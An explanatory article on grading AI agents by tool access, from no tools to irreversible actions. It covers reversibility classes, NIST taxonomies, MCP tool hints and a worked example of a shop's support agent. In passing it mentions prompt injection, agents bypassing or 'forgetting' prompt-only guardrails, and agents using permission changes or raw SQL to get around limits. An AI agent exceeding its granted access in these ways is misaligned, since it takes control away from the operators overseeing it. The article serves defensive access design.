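# Levels of AI agent access, from no tools to irreversible actions

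## Grading an agent by what its tools can reach

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take steps towards a goal as well as answer questions. A tool is a function the model can call to read, compute or change something, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that sends email. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and applies permissions. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer enquiries and make payments, and whoever deploys one must decide how much access to give it. One approach is to grant access in stages, from no tools at first up to actions that are hard or impossible to undo. Access here means what the agent is technically able to reach or change, regardless of its instructions.

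### From a request to an effect

On its own, a language model only produces text. If a user asks for today's weather in Vienna, the model can invent an answer or admit that it has none. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes how a model with a weather tool handles the same question. The model outputs a short structured text that names a function, get_weather, and a location, Vienna. This text has no effect on the world until the application around the model runs the function against an outside weather service. The application then adds the returned data to the model's context, the text the model works from, and the model writes its answer. In a longer task, the model writes another call instead, and the cycle repeats.

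If a function that pays an invoice replaces get_weather, the steps stay the same, but the call now moves money out of an account. The model still outputs only text, and the harness turns that text into a payment, so the harness is a natural place to set limits. It can leave the payment function off the list the model receives, reject the call, hold it until a person approves, or run it with credentials that work only on a test account. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) accordingly treats the configured system as the thing to judge: the model, the harness, the environment the system acts in, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it.

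A tool's name is a poor guide to what the tool can reach. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT user's Google Drive. An agent can access it through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user provides the login, or through a tool for running code if the user provides access tokens. Checking only for a "Drive tool" would miss the other two routes.

### The six stages

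The table orders access in six stages, with examples from an imagined agent that handles complaints for an online shop.

| Stage | What the agent can reach | Permitted, for example | Forbidden, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No tools | Only the text someone gives it | Summarise a complaint that a clerk pastes in | Look up the customer's earlier complaints |
| 1. Retrieval | A fixed collection chosen in advance | Search the shop's refund policy | Open a web page to which the policy links |
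| 2. Sandboxed tools | Code and files inside an isolated environment | Total a copied spreadsheet of returns | Send the total to an outside server |
| 3. Read-only live sources | Websites, databases and inboxes as they stand now | Check an order's delivery date | Change the delivery address |
| 4. Reversible writes | Changes that someone can put back | Save a draft reply for a clerk | Send the reply |
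| 5. Costly-to-undo actions | Payments, messages to outsiders, permanent deletions | Pay a refund within a fixed limit | Pay a refund above that limit |

An agent's furthest-reaching tool determines its stage, so an agent with forty search functions and one payment function is at stage 5. Even at that stage, the agent's access is limited, as the last row shows. Reading live sources (stage 3) ranks above running code in a sandbox (stage 2) because code in a sound sandbox changes nothing outside it, while an agent that reads live sources takes in text written by strangers. That text can contain a prompt injection, an instruction planted to make the agent work for someone else.

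The ladder is a synthesis of published schemes, not a published standard. The 2026 paper *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, by Safin and Balta, has the closest scheme, written for public offices and other regulated settings. It uses five levels: a model alone, safe local tools such as sandboxed code, read-only access to outside sources, writes that are easy to undo, and writes that are hard to undo. The six-stage version adds retrieval as a separate step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes retrieval as a kind of tool meant mainly to add to a model's knowledge, whereas tools in general can also let the model manipulate its environment. A fixed collection is also easier to vouch for than the open web, because the operator can inspect it beforehand and outsiders can't change it afterward. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) has a coarser scheme with three modes: read,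 write within the caller's own scope, and commit, which covers effects that are irreversible or extend beyond that scope.

All these schemes rank reading below writing and put the writes that are hardest to undo at the top. They agree less on where particular actions belong. Safin and Balta describe an agent that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit, and they count the email as reversible because the recipient can catch a mistake. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses emails to external parties as an example of actions that are hard to reverse. The difference in recipients may explain the disagreement, but it also means that "sends email" is too vague a description to determine an agent's stage.

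### The same model at different stages

Nothing in the table refers to a particular model. Safin and Balta point out that the same model may have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another. In their casework examples, a model with a search tool over a live case-law database can return a memo with citations, which is stage 3. Adding a function that creates a pending case note, which a caseworker can amend before submission, moves the agent to stage 4. A function that submits the completed filing moves it to stage 5, because taking a filing back requires a formal cancellation or an appeal. A statement such as "this model is safe for stage 4" therefore leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to know.

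It also conflates ability with authority, which Zhu and Cai distinguish. They observe that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, and that someone can give a weak model broad credentials. The second case is arguably worse, because the agent will make more mistakes with more at stake. Replacing a weak model with a strong one doesn't formally change the stage. In practice, though, the stronger model may find routes through a browser or a command line that the weaker one missed, which is a reason to check the limits again after an upgrade.

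### Access and autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without a person deciding each step. People confuse access with autonomy more often than with any other property, partly because both tend to grow as a product matures. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the two with examples. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs in the background all day, unwatched, has little access and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more access and less autonomy.

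Their own scale grades autonomy by the role left to the user. At the lowest level the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. The user then becomes a collaborator who shares the planning, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise, an approver who is needed only for specified risky steps, and finally an observer who can monitor the agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists other autonomy scales based on the agent's role or its performance on tasks. A security reviewer can't use any of these scales to determine whether an agent can delete the customer database, since even an agent at the observer level may have only a calculator as a tool.

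Singapore's framework makes the same separation with a single kind of software agent in four versions:

| | Smaller access | Larger access |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists directories; needs approval to read a specific file | Browses the web and modifies files, with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result on its own |

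Some products build the distinction into their settings. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, describes one setting for the technical boundary and another for when the agent must stop and ask. The first has a read-only mode, a mode that allows edits within the project's workspace, and a mode with no sandbox. The second ranges from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking. In read-only mode, Codex can still edit files and run commands with approval, so the label only describes what it can do without approval. It is safer to grade the agent by what it could do with approval, since a tired reviewer may grant it. Other documents blur the distinction. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness, lists modes much like those of Codex and calls them "coarse autonomy levels".

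Approval does not lower an agent's stage. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, determined by the tool and how hard the action is to undo in practice, not by who authorised it. A payment that a manager approved is as hard to recover as one that nobody reviewed, though approval makes it more likely that someone stops a wrong payment. Because people have fewer chances to correct an agent that runs with less supervision, Safin and Balta conclude that higher autonomy calls for narrower access. Their examples of workable combinations are an agent that scans new legislation unattended but cannot alter any official record, and an agent that can update official records but acts only when an operator triggers each step.

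### Access and instructions

The system around a model determines what it can access, and instructions in the model's context don't change that. An agent told never to delete records can still call the delete function. The agent will probably comply most of the time, but a misreading or a prompt injection can defeat the instruction, and nothing else prevents the deletion. Safin and Balta contrast this with what they call tool fencing, where the tool's own validation layer rejects any call outside set bounds. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls, IMDA similarly recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" guardrails that exist only in the prompt.

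An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has fewer choices than one told to use its judgement, and IMDA counts this among the factors that determine an agent's autonomy. The agent's stage, however, depends on what would happen if it ignored all its instructions.

### The two NIST taxonomies

The US government has tried to create a shared vocabulary for tools. In August 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published two taxonomies in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*. The taxonomies followed a workshop with about 140 experts, who proposed seven ways to classify tools, including by function, access patterns, risk, reliability and autonomy, but did not settle on one.

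The first taxonomy sorts tools by function. Perception tools, such as internal databases and internet search, let a model observe something. Reasoning tools, such as scratchpads, calculators and memory, help it think beyond a single pass. Action tools affect the environment directly. This group is very broad and includes logins, browser and computer use, running code, calendars, robotic arms, phone calls and other agents.

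The second taxonomy is closer to a ladder of access. It is a grid of three permissions (read only, constrained write, and write) and two environments (trusted and untrusted). In a trusted environment, the read-only example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents the system retrieves. The constrained-write example is using one particular application through its interface, and the write example is a coding agent in a trusted repository. In an untrusted environment, the examples are, respectively, deep research, where an agent reads widely across the web, browser use, and computer use, where it operates a whole machine.

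The grid's read-only column matches the difference between stages 1 and 3, where the permission is the same and only the trust in the source changes. Its write columns record how broadly a tool can write, while stages 4 and 5 depend on whether anyone can undo the write. A coding agent with full write permission in a repository that keeps every past version can do a lot of damage that an engineer can reverse, whereas a tool restricted to one payment service can lose money permanently. NIST invites users to add finer gradations of write permission, and reversibility is the obvious one to add. The taxonomies are descriptive and set no requirements. Work towards standards began later, with the AI Agent Standards Initiative that NIST launched in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity.

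### What agents hold and what they do

Two studies published in 2026 give some idea of how much access agents have in practice. One, by Stein at the UK AI Security Institute, examines the tools available to agents. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the widely used standard for offering tools to agents. An MCP server is a small program that packages one or more tools. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub and the Smithery registry for public servers, reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 verified servers, and extracted 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, following NIST's functional taxonomy. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

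About half of the tools were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. However, action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months, mainly because developers adopted general tools for operating browsers and computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the starting share as 24%. The small group of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

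Stein calls downloads a proxy for use, but they are a loose one. A download shows that someone installed a server, perhaps only to try it, but not that an agent used any of its tools. Download figures existed for 3,854 of the servers, and the calculation treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The figures also miss tools that run remotely or that companies build for themselves. The rise from 27% to 65% is large enough that the direction is probably right, but the actual share of agent activity could be quite different.

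The other study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API and used its model Claude to classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as an upper bound. Claude also could not tell production work from tests or see safeguards outside the context of the call.

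Stein's 65% and Anthropic's 0.8% measure different things. Stein's "action" covers anything that modifies an environment, including file edits and code run in a sandbox, so it spans stages 2, 4 and 5. Anthropic's figure covers only actions that nobody can undo. Stein also counts a browser tool once when a developer installs it, while Anthropic counts each call the agent then makes, and there may be thousands, nearly all of them harmless clicks. Software engineering made up almost half of Anthropic's sample, and coding agents make long runs of small edits, which lowers the irreversible share further.

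Neither number gives the share of agents at stage 5, because an agent's stage depends on what it could do. An agent that could empty an account but never has would add nothing to the 0.8%. Although 0.8% is a small share, it amounts to about 8,000 calls in this sample alone.

### When more access is not more risk

The main objection to any ladder of this kind is that a higher level of access does not always carry more risk. An agent that can read a hospital's patient records but change nothing is at stage 3, while one that can edit and delete scratch files in an engineer's temporary folder is at stage 4. Yet most people would worry far more about the first, because it could disclose a diagnosis to the wrong person, and restoring a backup would not undo that.

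In Anthropic's data, a task that only reads information can score as riskier than one that moves money. Claude rated groups of similar tool calls for risk from 1 to 10, and retrieving and displaying patient medical records averaged 4.4, against 2.2 for autonomous cryptocurrency trading. These scores are a model's rough judgements, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, so the gap is weak evidence about trading.

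One response is to replace the single ladder with scores for several properties. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, with separate scores for what it may do and how sensitive its data are. A 3 on any dimension makes the whole agent high risk. This handles the hospital case, because a read-only agent with access to regulated data is rated high risk however little it can change. The drawback is that many agents will reach the top tier, since long-term memory alone scores a 3. The label also does not show whether memory, data or payments caused the rating.

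The better reply is to keep the stage and record the sensitivity of the data next to it, as in "stage 3, identifiable patient records" or "stage 4, scratch files". *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) associates reading mainly with the risk that data will leak, and writing with the risks of lasting changes and impersonation. The stage therefore indicates what kind of failure to expect, and the sensitivity indicates how bad it would be. The record should also include the volume of data. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk tiers to individual calls, so it can give a narrow lookup and a bulk export different tiers even when both use the same tool. The hospital agent needs a cap on how many records one query can return and tight control over where its output goes, while the agent with the scratch files mostly needs a backup.

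## Sorting an agent's tools by what they can change

Because an agent's furthest-reaching tool determines its stage, whoever assigns the stage has to rate the tools first. The following procedure rates them by their effects, not their names:

1. List every tool the agent can call and every credential those tools use.
2. For each tool, ask what a successful call changes, who can see the change, and who can restore the earlier state.
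3. Rate the tool by its worst effect.
4. Lower the rating only for narrowly defined arguments (the values the agent passes to the tool).
5. Give anything unknown the highest rating.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out the rules behind steps 2 to 5 and five classes for how far someone can undo an action. The inventory that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes for banks and similar firms is a useful model for step 1. That paper is a working draft, open for comment.

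### Listing tools and credentials

Hsu and colleagues propose an inventory that includes the tool catalogue, the catalogues of any connected MCP servers, and the credentials and roles the agent holds. Credentials determine what a tool can do in practice. If a firm's policy specifies read-only access but the deployed credential can write, the firm records a conflict under the draft. A reviewer assigning a stage should go by the credential.

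An MCP server sends a list of its tools on request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, that list may change over time and may depend on the permissions that come with the request. A reviewer who logs in as an administrator could therefore see different tools from those the agent gets. Tool names are expected to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a "search" tool that does something different. The inventory should name the server next to each tool, and someone should repeat the inventory with the agent's credentials whenever the list changes.

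If an agent can hand work to a second agent, Hsu and colleagues also list what the second agent may do on its behalf. In their example, one subagent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. Together they can do a job that none of them can do alone, so reviewing each subagent separately would miss that capability.

### What a successful call changes

Waghmare and Sufi rate a call assuming it does what was requested. Their classes don't cover malfunctions, so a call with a good rating could still overwrite the wrong file because of a bug. The rating also depends on the authority and means of recovery that a particular actor, the principal, already has. The principal might be the account the agent runs under.

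Exact restoration has three conditions. First, the earlier state must be recorded in full, either in a version history the principal can open or in a copy made before the call. Second, the principal must already be able to write that state back without help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition, because it can show what a field used to contain without giving the agent a way to restore it.

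The condition about outside help is stricter than the everyday meaning of "reversible". A deletion does not qualify if only a database administrator can restore the record from last night's backup, because the mistake stands until the administrator has time to fix it. The condition about outsiders rules out most messages. Waghmare and Sufi treat intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can later delete the stored message, because the recipient may have read it.

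The table gives their five classes, with the nearest stages of the six-stage ladder added in the last column.

| Class | Recovery criterion | Default policy | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0. No effect | Nothing changes outside, within a declared boundary | Act without asking | 0 to 3 |
| R1. Restorable | The call meets all three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify | 4 |
| R2. Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a cost with a known limit | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance | 4 if the cost is trivial, otherwise 5 |
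| R3. Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state also belong here | Ask each time | 5 |
| R4. Irreversible | Disclosure, destruction without recovery, or another effect that nobody can recall or make good | Never act autonomously | 5 |

A person may still authorise an R4 action. The software that accompanies the scheme is simpler than the table. By default, it asks for approval of actions rated R2 or higher and leaves R0 and R1 to the client's existing rules, so a call rated R0 may still trigger a prompt.

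The classes only partly match the stages. R0 covers four stages because using a calculator and reading a live inbox both leave the world unchanged. The stages separate these tools by whose text the agent reads and what data it can reach, which reversibility does not measure. For sandboxed actions, the class depends on which changes count. Deleting every file in a disposable sandbox is R0 if only changes outside the sandbox count, but could be R4 if changes to the files themselves count.

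R2 includes actions from both stage 4 and stage 5. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments, deleting a newly created database table left an empty internal table behind, a difference most operators would accept. Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee is also compensable, but a few hundred such cancellations would be expensive. R3's problem, which its authors acknowledge, is that it combines changes that need a person's help to reverse with all changes to access, including a permission that a manager could withdraw in seconds. It still makes sense to put the permission in stage 5, because someone can use it before the manager notices.

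*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes (idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible). They are modelled on sagas, a database technique that pairs each step of a long transaction with a step that compensates for it. The paper counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would rate an email to an outsider R4. Zhai and colleagues want to know whether an agent can still satisfy a user who changes the request halfway through, and a correction may be good enough for that. But it doesn't help a customer whose address has gone to a stranger. The paper's "reversible" class also requires only that an inverse action exists, even if the agent lacks permission to perform it. For setting access, Waghmare and Sufi's stricter scheme is better.

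### The worst effect and its exceptions

Many tools can do harmless or harmful things depending on their arguments. Waghmare and Sufi give such a tool a base rating that reflects its broadest effect. Rules then lower the rating for narrower uses, and the first matching rule applies. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the base rating stays.

A rule of this kind should match a specific safe form, not just check that alarming words are absent. In SQL, the standard language for databases, a statement that begins with SELECT normally reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data, so rating every SELECT statement R0 is unsafe. A sounder rule accepts one complete query, such as a lookup in the orders table, in which only the order number varies. A tool's options are also easy to overlook. During Waghmare and Sufi's own review, an AI assistant proposed R0 for a tool called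 browser_find and missed an option that names an output file.

Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on their rules, and the classifier chose the expected class in all of them. They derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the result shows only that the software applies the rules as written, not that the rules are right about the tools.

Unknown tools start at R4 unless a trusted server describes them. This is inconvenient because every new tool will trigger approval requests until someone rates it, but otherwise an agent could gain a payment function without anyone noticing. An operator may lower a rating for a particular deployment by recording the reason, for example that the harness saves a copy of a private file before each edit. If the harness can't confirm the copy, the original rating returns. No operator may lower the rating of a disclosure.

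### Twelve action classes from finance

Hsu and colleagues address the same problem by grouping actions according to the kind of work an agent does. Their twelve classes range from reading to creating other agents. The last two columns of the table are approximate translations.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility in the draft | Nearest R class | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Read | Query transactions, search a policy | Not applicable | R0 | 1 or 3 |
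| A2. Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile in memory | Not applicable | R0 | 2 |
| A3. Draft for a person | Emails, memos, code | Full | R0 or R1 | 0 or 4 |
| A4. Recommend or route | Suggest a decision, escalate a case | Full | R0 or R1 | 0 or 4 |
| A5. Write internally | Case notes, tickets, customer records | Reversible | R1 or R2 | 4 |
| A6. Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Partial | R1 to R3 | 4 or 5 |
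| A7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard | R4 | 5 |
| A8. Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partial | R2 or R3 | 5 |
| A9. Move funds | Release a wire transfer | None | R3 or R4 | 5 |
| A10. File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity, submit returns | None, with legal effect | R4 | 5 |
| A11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | None, and amplifies risk | R3 or R4 | 5 |
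| A12. Delegate | Create subagents, pass on credentials | Amplifies | No equivalent | At least the subagent's stage |

These classes are easier to discuss with people who run a business. A compliance officer knows what a regulatory filing is and can say whether an agent should make one. The draft has each firm list the classes it permits and prohibits, so a tester can check whether the agent's actual permissions exceed what the firm allows.

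The weakness is that each class has an assumed degree of reversibility. An update to a customer record counts as reversible, but it can be undone only if the system keeps the old value and the agent can write it back. A draft returned as plain text changes nothing, while a draft saved in a shared system is a write. This is why A3 and A4 each correspond to two stages. A1 doesn't distinguish a fixed collection from a live inbox, and the draft that defines the A classes doesn't cover data leaks from reading. A firm can use the A classes to state what it permits and the R classes to test whether a given tool fits that description.

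A11 and A12 don't fit any ladder that rates one action at a time. An agent that can change permissions may be able to give itself a tool that nobody has rated, and one that can create subagents may be able to act through their tools. Such an agent's stage depends on the tools it could acquire as well as the ones it already has.

The draft separates actions from autonomy, as the six stages do. Judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read ranks below an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

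### The four hints in MCP

An operator with hundreds of tools will want to automate some of this work, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers a starting point. Its schema defines the following four yes-or-no hints, which a server can attach to each tool.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
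| Destructive | The tool may destroy something; if false, it only adds | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside entities, as web search does; if false, its domain is closed | True |

The hints first appeared in March 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to them in the current revision, from July 2026. By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can change things, destroy them and reach the outside world. The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only.

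An idempotent tool can still be unsafe. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, so a delete function can be idempotent even though it removes the file. The idempotent hint helps a client decide whether to retry a failed call. Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" differently, for actions that leave the world unchanged.

A larger problem is that the server's developer writes the hints and the protocol doesn't check them. A server can label a tool read-only and delete files with it anyway. The schema therefore includes a warning that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. In a post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) recall that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust.

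The maintainers say that how far to rely on the hints depends on who runs the server. A company that operates its own servers can base its policy on them, but hints from an unknown server are at best informative. They write that most clients treat installing a server as a decision to trust it. They also warn that even an accurate hint doesn't restrict what a tool can do. An operator who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out needs network controls or a sandbox.

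A reviewer can still use untrusted hints as a reason for more caution. If a server marks its own tool as destructive, believing it leads to a few unnecessary confirmation prompts at most. But someone should check a read-only label before relaxing any safeguards.

Many servers don't provide even that much information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the hints of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026. The destructive hint was present on 65.8% of them, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. The hint was informative for only 12.9% of tools, and 3.1% were marked destructive. One large publisher accounted for much of the meaningless labelling.

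A hint also has no effect unless the client acts on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source hosts, the applications and developer kits through which models call tools, and found no approval step in the default setup of 32. In those 32, a destructive label changes nothing until a developer adds an approval step.

### How far the hints agree with a closer look

Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with a registry they built, which rates 536 tools on 20 MCP servers: 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. These proportions describe the chosen servers and are weak evidence about tools in general.

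For the comparison, they translated the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, open-world tools became R4, non-destructive closed-world tools R1, and destructive closed-world tools R3. No tool became R2, which requires that a further action can remedy the effect at a known cost, because the hints have no place to name that action, its cost or the period in which it works.

They found usable hints for 481 of the 536 tools. The two ratings differed for 118 of these, about a quarter, including all 13 R2 tools that could be compared. The rating based on hints was higher in 85 cases and lower in 33.

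The overall agreement of three quarters overstates how well the hints work, because 353 of the 363 matches were in R0 or R4. The hints matched only 10 of the 80 comparable tools that the registry put in R1, R2 or R3. They are fairly good at separating reads from everything else, but poor at the distinctions an operator needs to decide which writes an agent may make alone.

The differences would also affect which tools need approval. If a client requests approval from R2 upwards, using the hints instead of the registry would change the result for 61 tools. For 41 of them, only the hints would trigger a request, which would mostly waste a reviewer's time. For the other 20, only the registry would trigger one, and those include ten tools that their servers mark as read-only but the registry rates R4. An operator would want to check those ten first. Some may be registry errors, since Waghmare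 and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance and still call its entries drafts.

The comparison used the previous revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but it should also apply to the current one because the hints have not changed. The hints may change later, since the charter of the MCP interest group on annotations mentions six separate proposals to alter them.

### How uncertain the ratings are

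Waghmare and Sufi also tested the registry. Sufi reviewed 150 of its tools and rated 148, leaving two Stripe payment tools unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

The registry and the review match for about half the sampled tools, but this doesn't show how often the registry is right. Sufi, who reviewed the ratings, is a coauthor, and for 139 of the tools he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Some of those proposals were wrong. Nobody established the correct ratings independently, so where the registry and the review differ, either could be mistaken. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, which are rare in the registry and hard to rate. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would give a match rate of about 74%.

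The review confirmed only one of the registry's 31 R1 (restorable) labels, compared with 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels. Of the other 30 R1 tools, 15 moved to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. If tools at R2 and above required approval, an agent could use all 31 without asking under the registry's labels, but only one under the review's.

Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions that the definitions leave open. If an agent edits a shared document and the document's followers receive an alert, Waghmare and Sufi's convention is to consider only whether the agent can restore the document. A reviewer who counts the alert as a disclosure will rate the same edit higher. The definitions also leave open who performs the recovery, and an administrator may be able to reverse an edit that the agent cannot. Reviewers may also disagree about whether to count the chance that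 something goes wrong, although the classes assume a successful call.

These boundaries lie close to the line between stages 4 and 5, so they affect how much an agent may do. Next to each rating, an operator should write down its assumptions: which state it covers, whose authority counts, and whether notifications matter. Two people should rate the doubtful tools separately, before either sees an AI's suggestion. If their ratings fall on different sides of the line, the higher one should stand until someone has tested the recovery.

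### A support agent with eight tools

Suppose an online shop wants to deploy a customer-support agent with eight tools. The table shows a rating for each tool, based on assumptions the shop would have to check.

| Tool | What a successful call changes | R class | Action class | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search help pages | Nothing; the shop wrote the pages | R0 | A1 | 1 |
| Read an order | Nothing; the result includes a name and address | R0 | A1 | 3 |
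| Run a calculation | Nothing outside the sandbox | R0 | A2 | 2 |
| Draft a reply | Saves a draft that only staff can see | R1 | A3 | 4 |
| Send a reply | Delivers text to the customer | R4 | A7 | 5 |
| Edit a ticket | Changes internal fields | R1, if the harness blocks public comments | A5 | 4 |
| Refund up to 100 dollars | Moves money to the customer | R3 | A9 | 5 |
| Run arbitrary SQL | Anything the database account permits | R4 | Up to A11 | 5 |

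The reads and the calculation are easy to sort. The draft is restorable because the ticket system keeps earlier versions, the agent can put them back, and no customer sees the draft. Sending it belongs in a different category, even if the text is identical.

The ticket tool is an example of how a rating can go down. As supplied, it can change a priority, reassign a ticket, add an internal note or post a comment that the customer sees. It starts at R4 because the public comment is its worst effect. A rule can lower calls that change only the internal fields to R1, provided the system keeps the old values and the agent can restore them. That helps decide which calls need approval, but the agent stays at stage 5 because it could still post a public comment. The tool belongs at stage 4 only if the harness rejects all public comments.

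The refund tool is the hardest to rate. Recovering a refund usually means asking the customer to return the money, so the tool rates R3. If the payment provider lets the shop cancel a pending refund itself for a known fee, R2 would be fair until the cancellation window closes. The tool belongs at stage 5 under either rating. A limit of 100 dollars per refund doesn't make refunds reversible, and 200 mistaken refunds could still cost 20,000 dollars, so the shop should also limit the daily total.

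If the shop decides against stage 5 for now and removes the functions for replies and refunds, six tools remain. Five of them are at stage 4 or below, but the SQL tool keeps the agent at stage 5. With full rights to the database, the agent could delete every order, change prices or read every customer's details. If the database also stores ticket comments or the refund limit, the agent could get around the restrictions on other tools. The rating depends on what the SQL tool can do, even if the shop added it only to look up delivery dates.

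Zhai and colleagues define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. Five of the eight tools here qualify, a ratio of 0.63. Removing replies and refunds raises it to five in six, or 0.83, although the most dangerous tool is still there. The ratio may help estimate how often an agent will encounter an action it can't undo, but an operator setting access limits needs to know the worst case, which the ratio doesn't show.

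The shop can fix this by replacing the SQL tool with a few fixed queries that take an order number, and running them under an account that can read only the tables they need. The delivery lookup then becomes R0 and belongs at stage 3, next to the tool that reads an order. Without replies and refunds, the agent is now at stage 4. If the shop later restores those two functions, the agent returns to stage 5, but its only high-stakes actions are writing to customers and refunding them up to 100 dollars at a time.

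## No tools, and retrieval from a fixed collection

The shop in the last example removed tools from an agent that had too many. It could instead start with a model that has no tools and add them only when the work requires them. To judge when that is, it needs to know how much a model can do with text alone.

### What a model can do without tools

A model at stage 0 can reason, write and advise, and the strongest models do this very well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs. The model had no tools and a limit of 256,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. It produced four solutions to each problem, and a panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one solution per problem and gave each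 full marks, for a total of 42 points against a gold-medal cutoff of 29.

A model with no tools can't check whether a parcel left the warehouse this morning. Its training data end at some date (June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1), and it has no later information unless someone adds it to the prompt. It can write a program and predict the output, but it can't run the program to check the prediction. It also can't change a record or send a message.

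The typical failure at this stage is a wrong answer that sounds right. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. With no tools, the model has nothing to check its answer against, so the reader has to check it.

A stage 0 model affects the world only through its reader, such as a clerk who sends the suggested reply or an engineer who runs the suggested command. This protects the shop only if the reader is a person who might refuse. If a developer writes a script that emails each answer to the customer, the system is at stage 5, even though the model's list of tools is still empty.

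A reader can also use the model's answers to do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model can give such advice without tools. Stage 0 limits only what the agent can reach, so an operator still needs separate safeguards on what the model will explain.

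### How much tools add

The fairest way to measure what tools add is to compare one model's scores on the same test with and without them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects, is a common choice. Another test, ArXivMath, takes its problems from recent mathematics papers.

| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
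| Claude Fable 5.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ArXivMath | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 |

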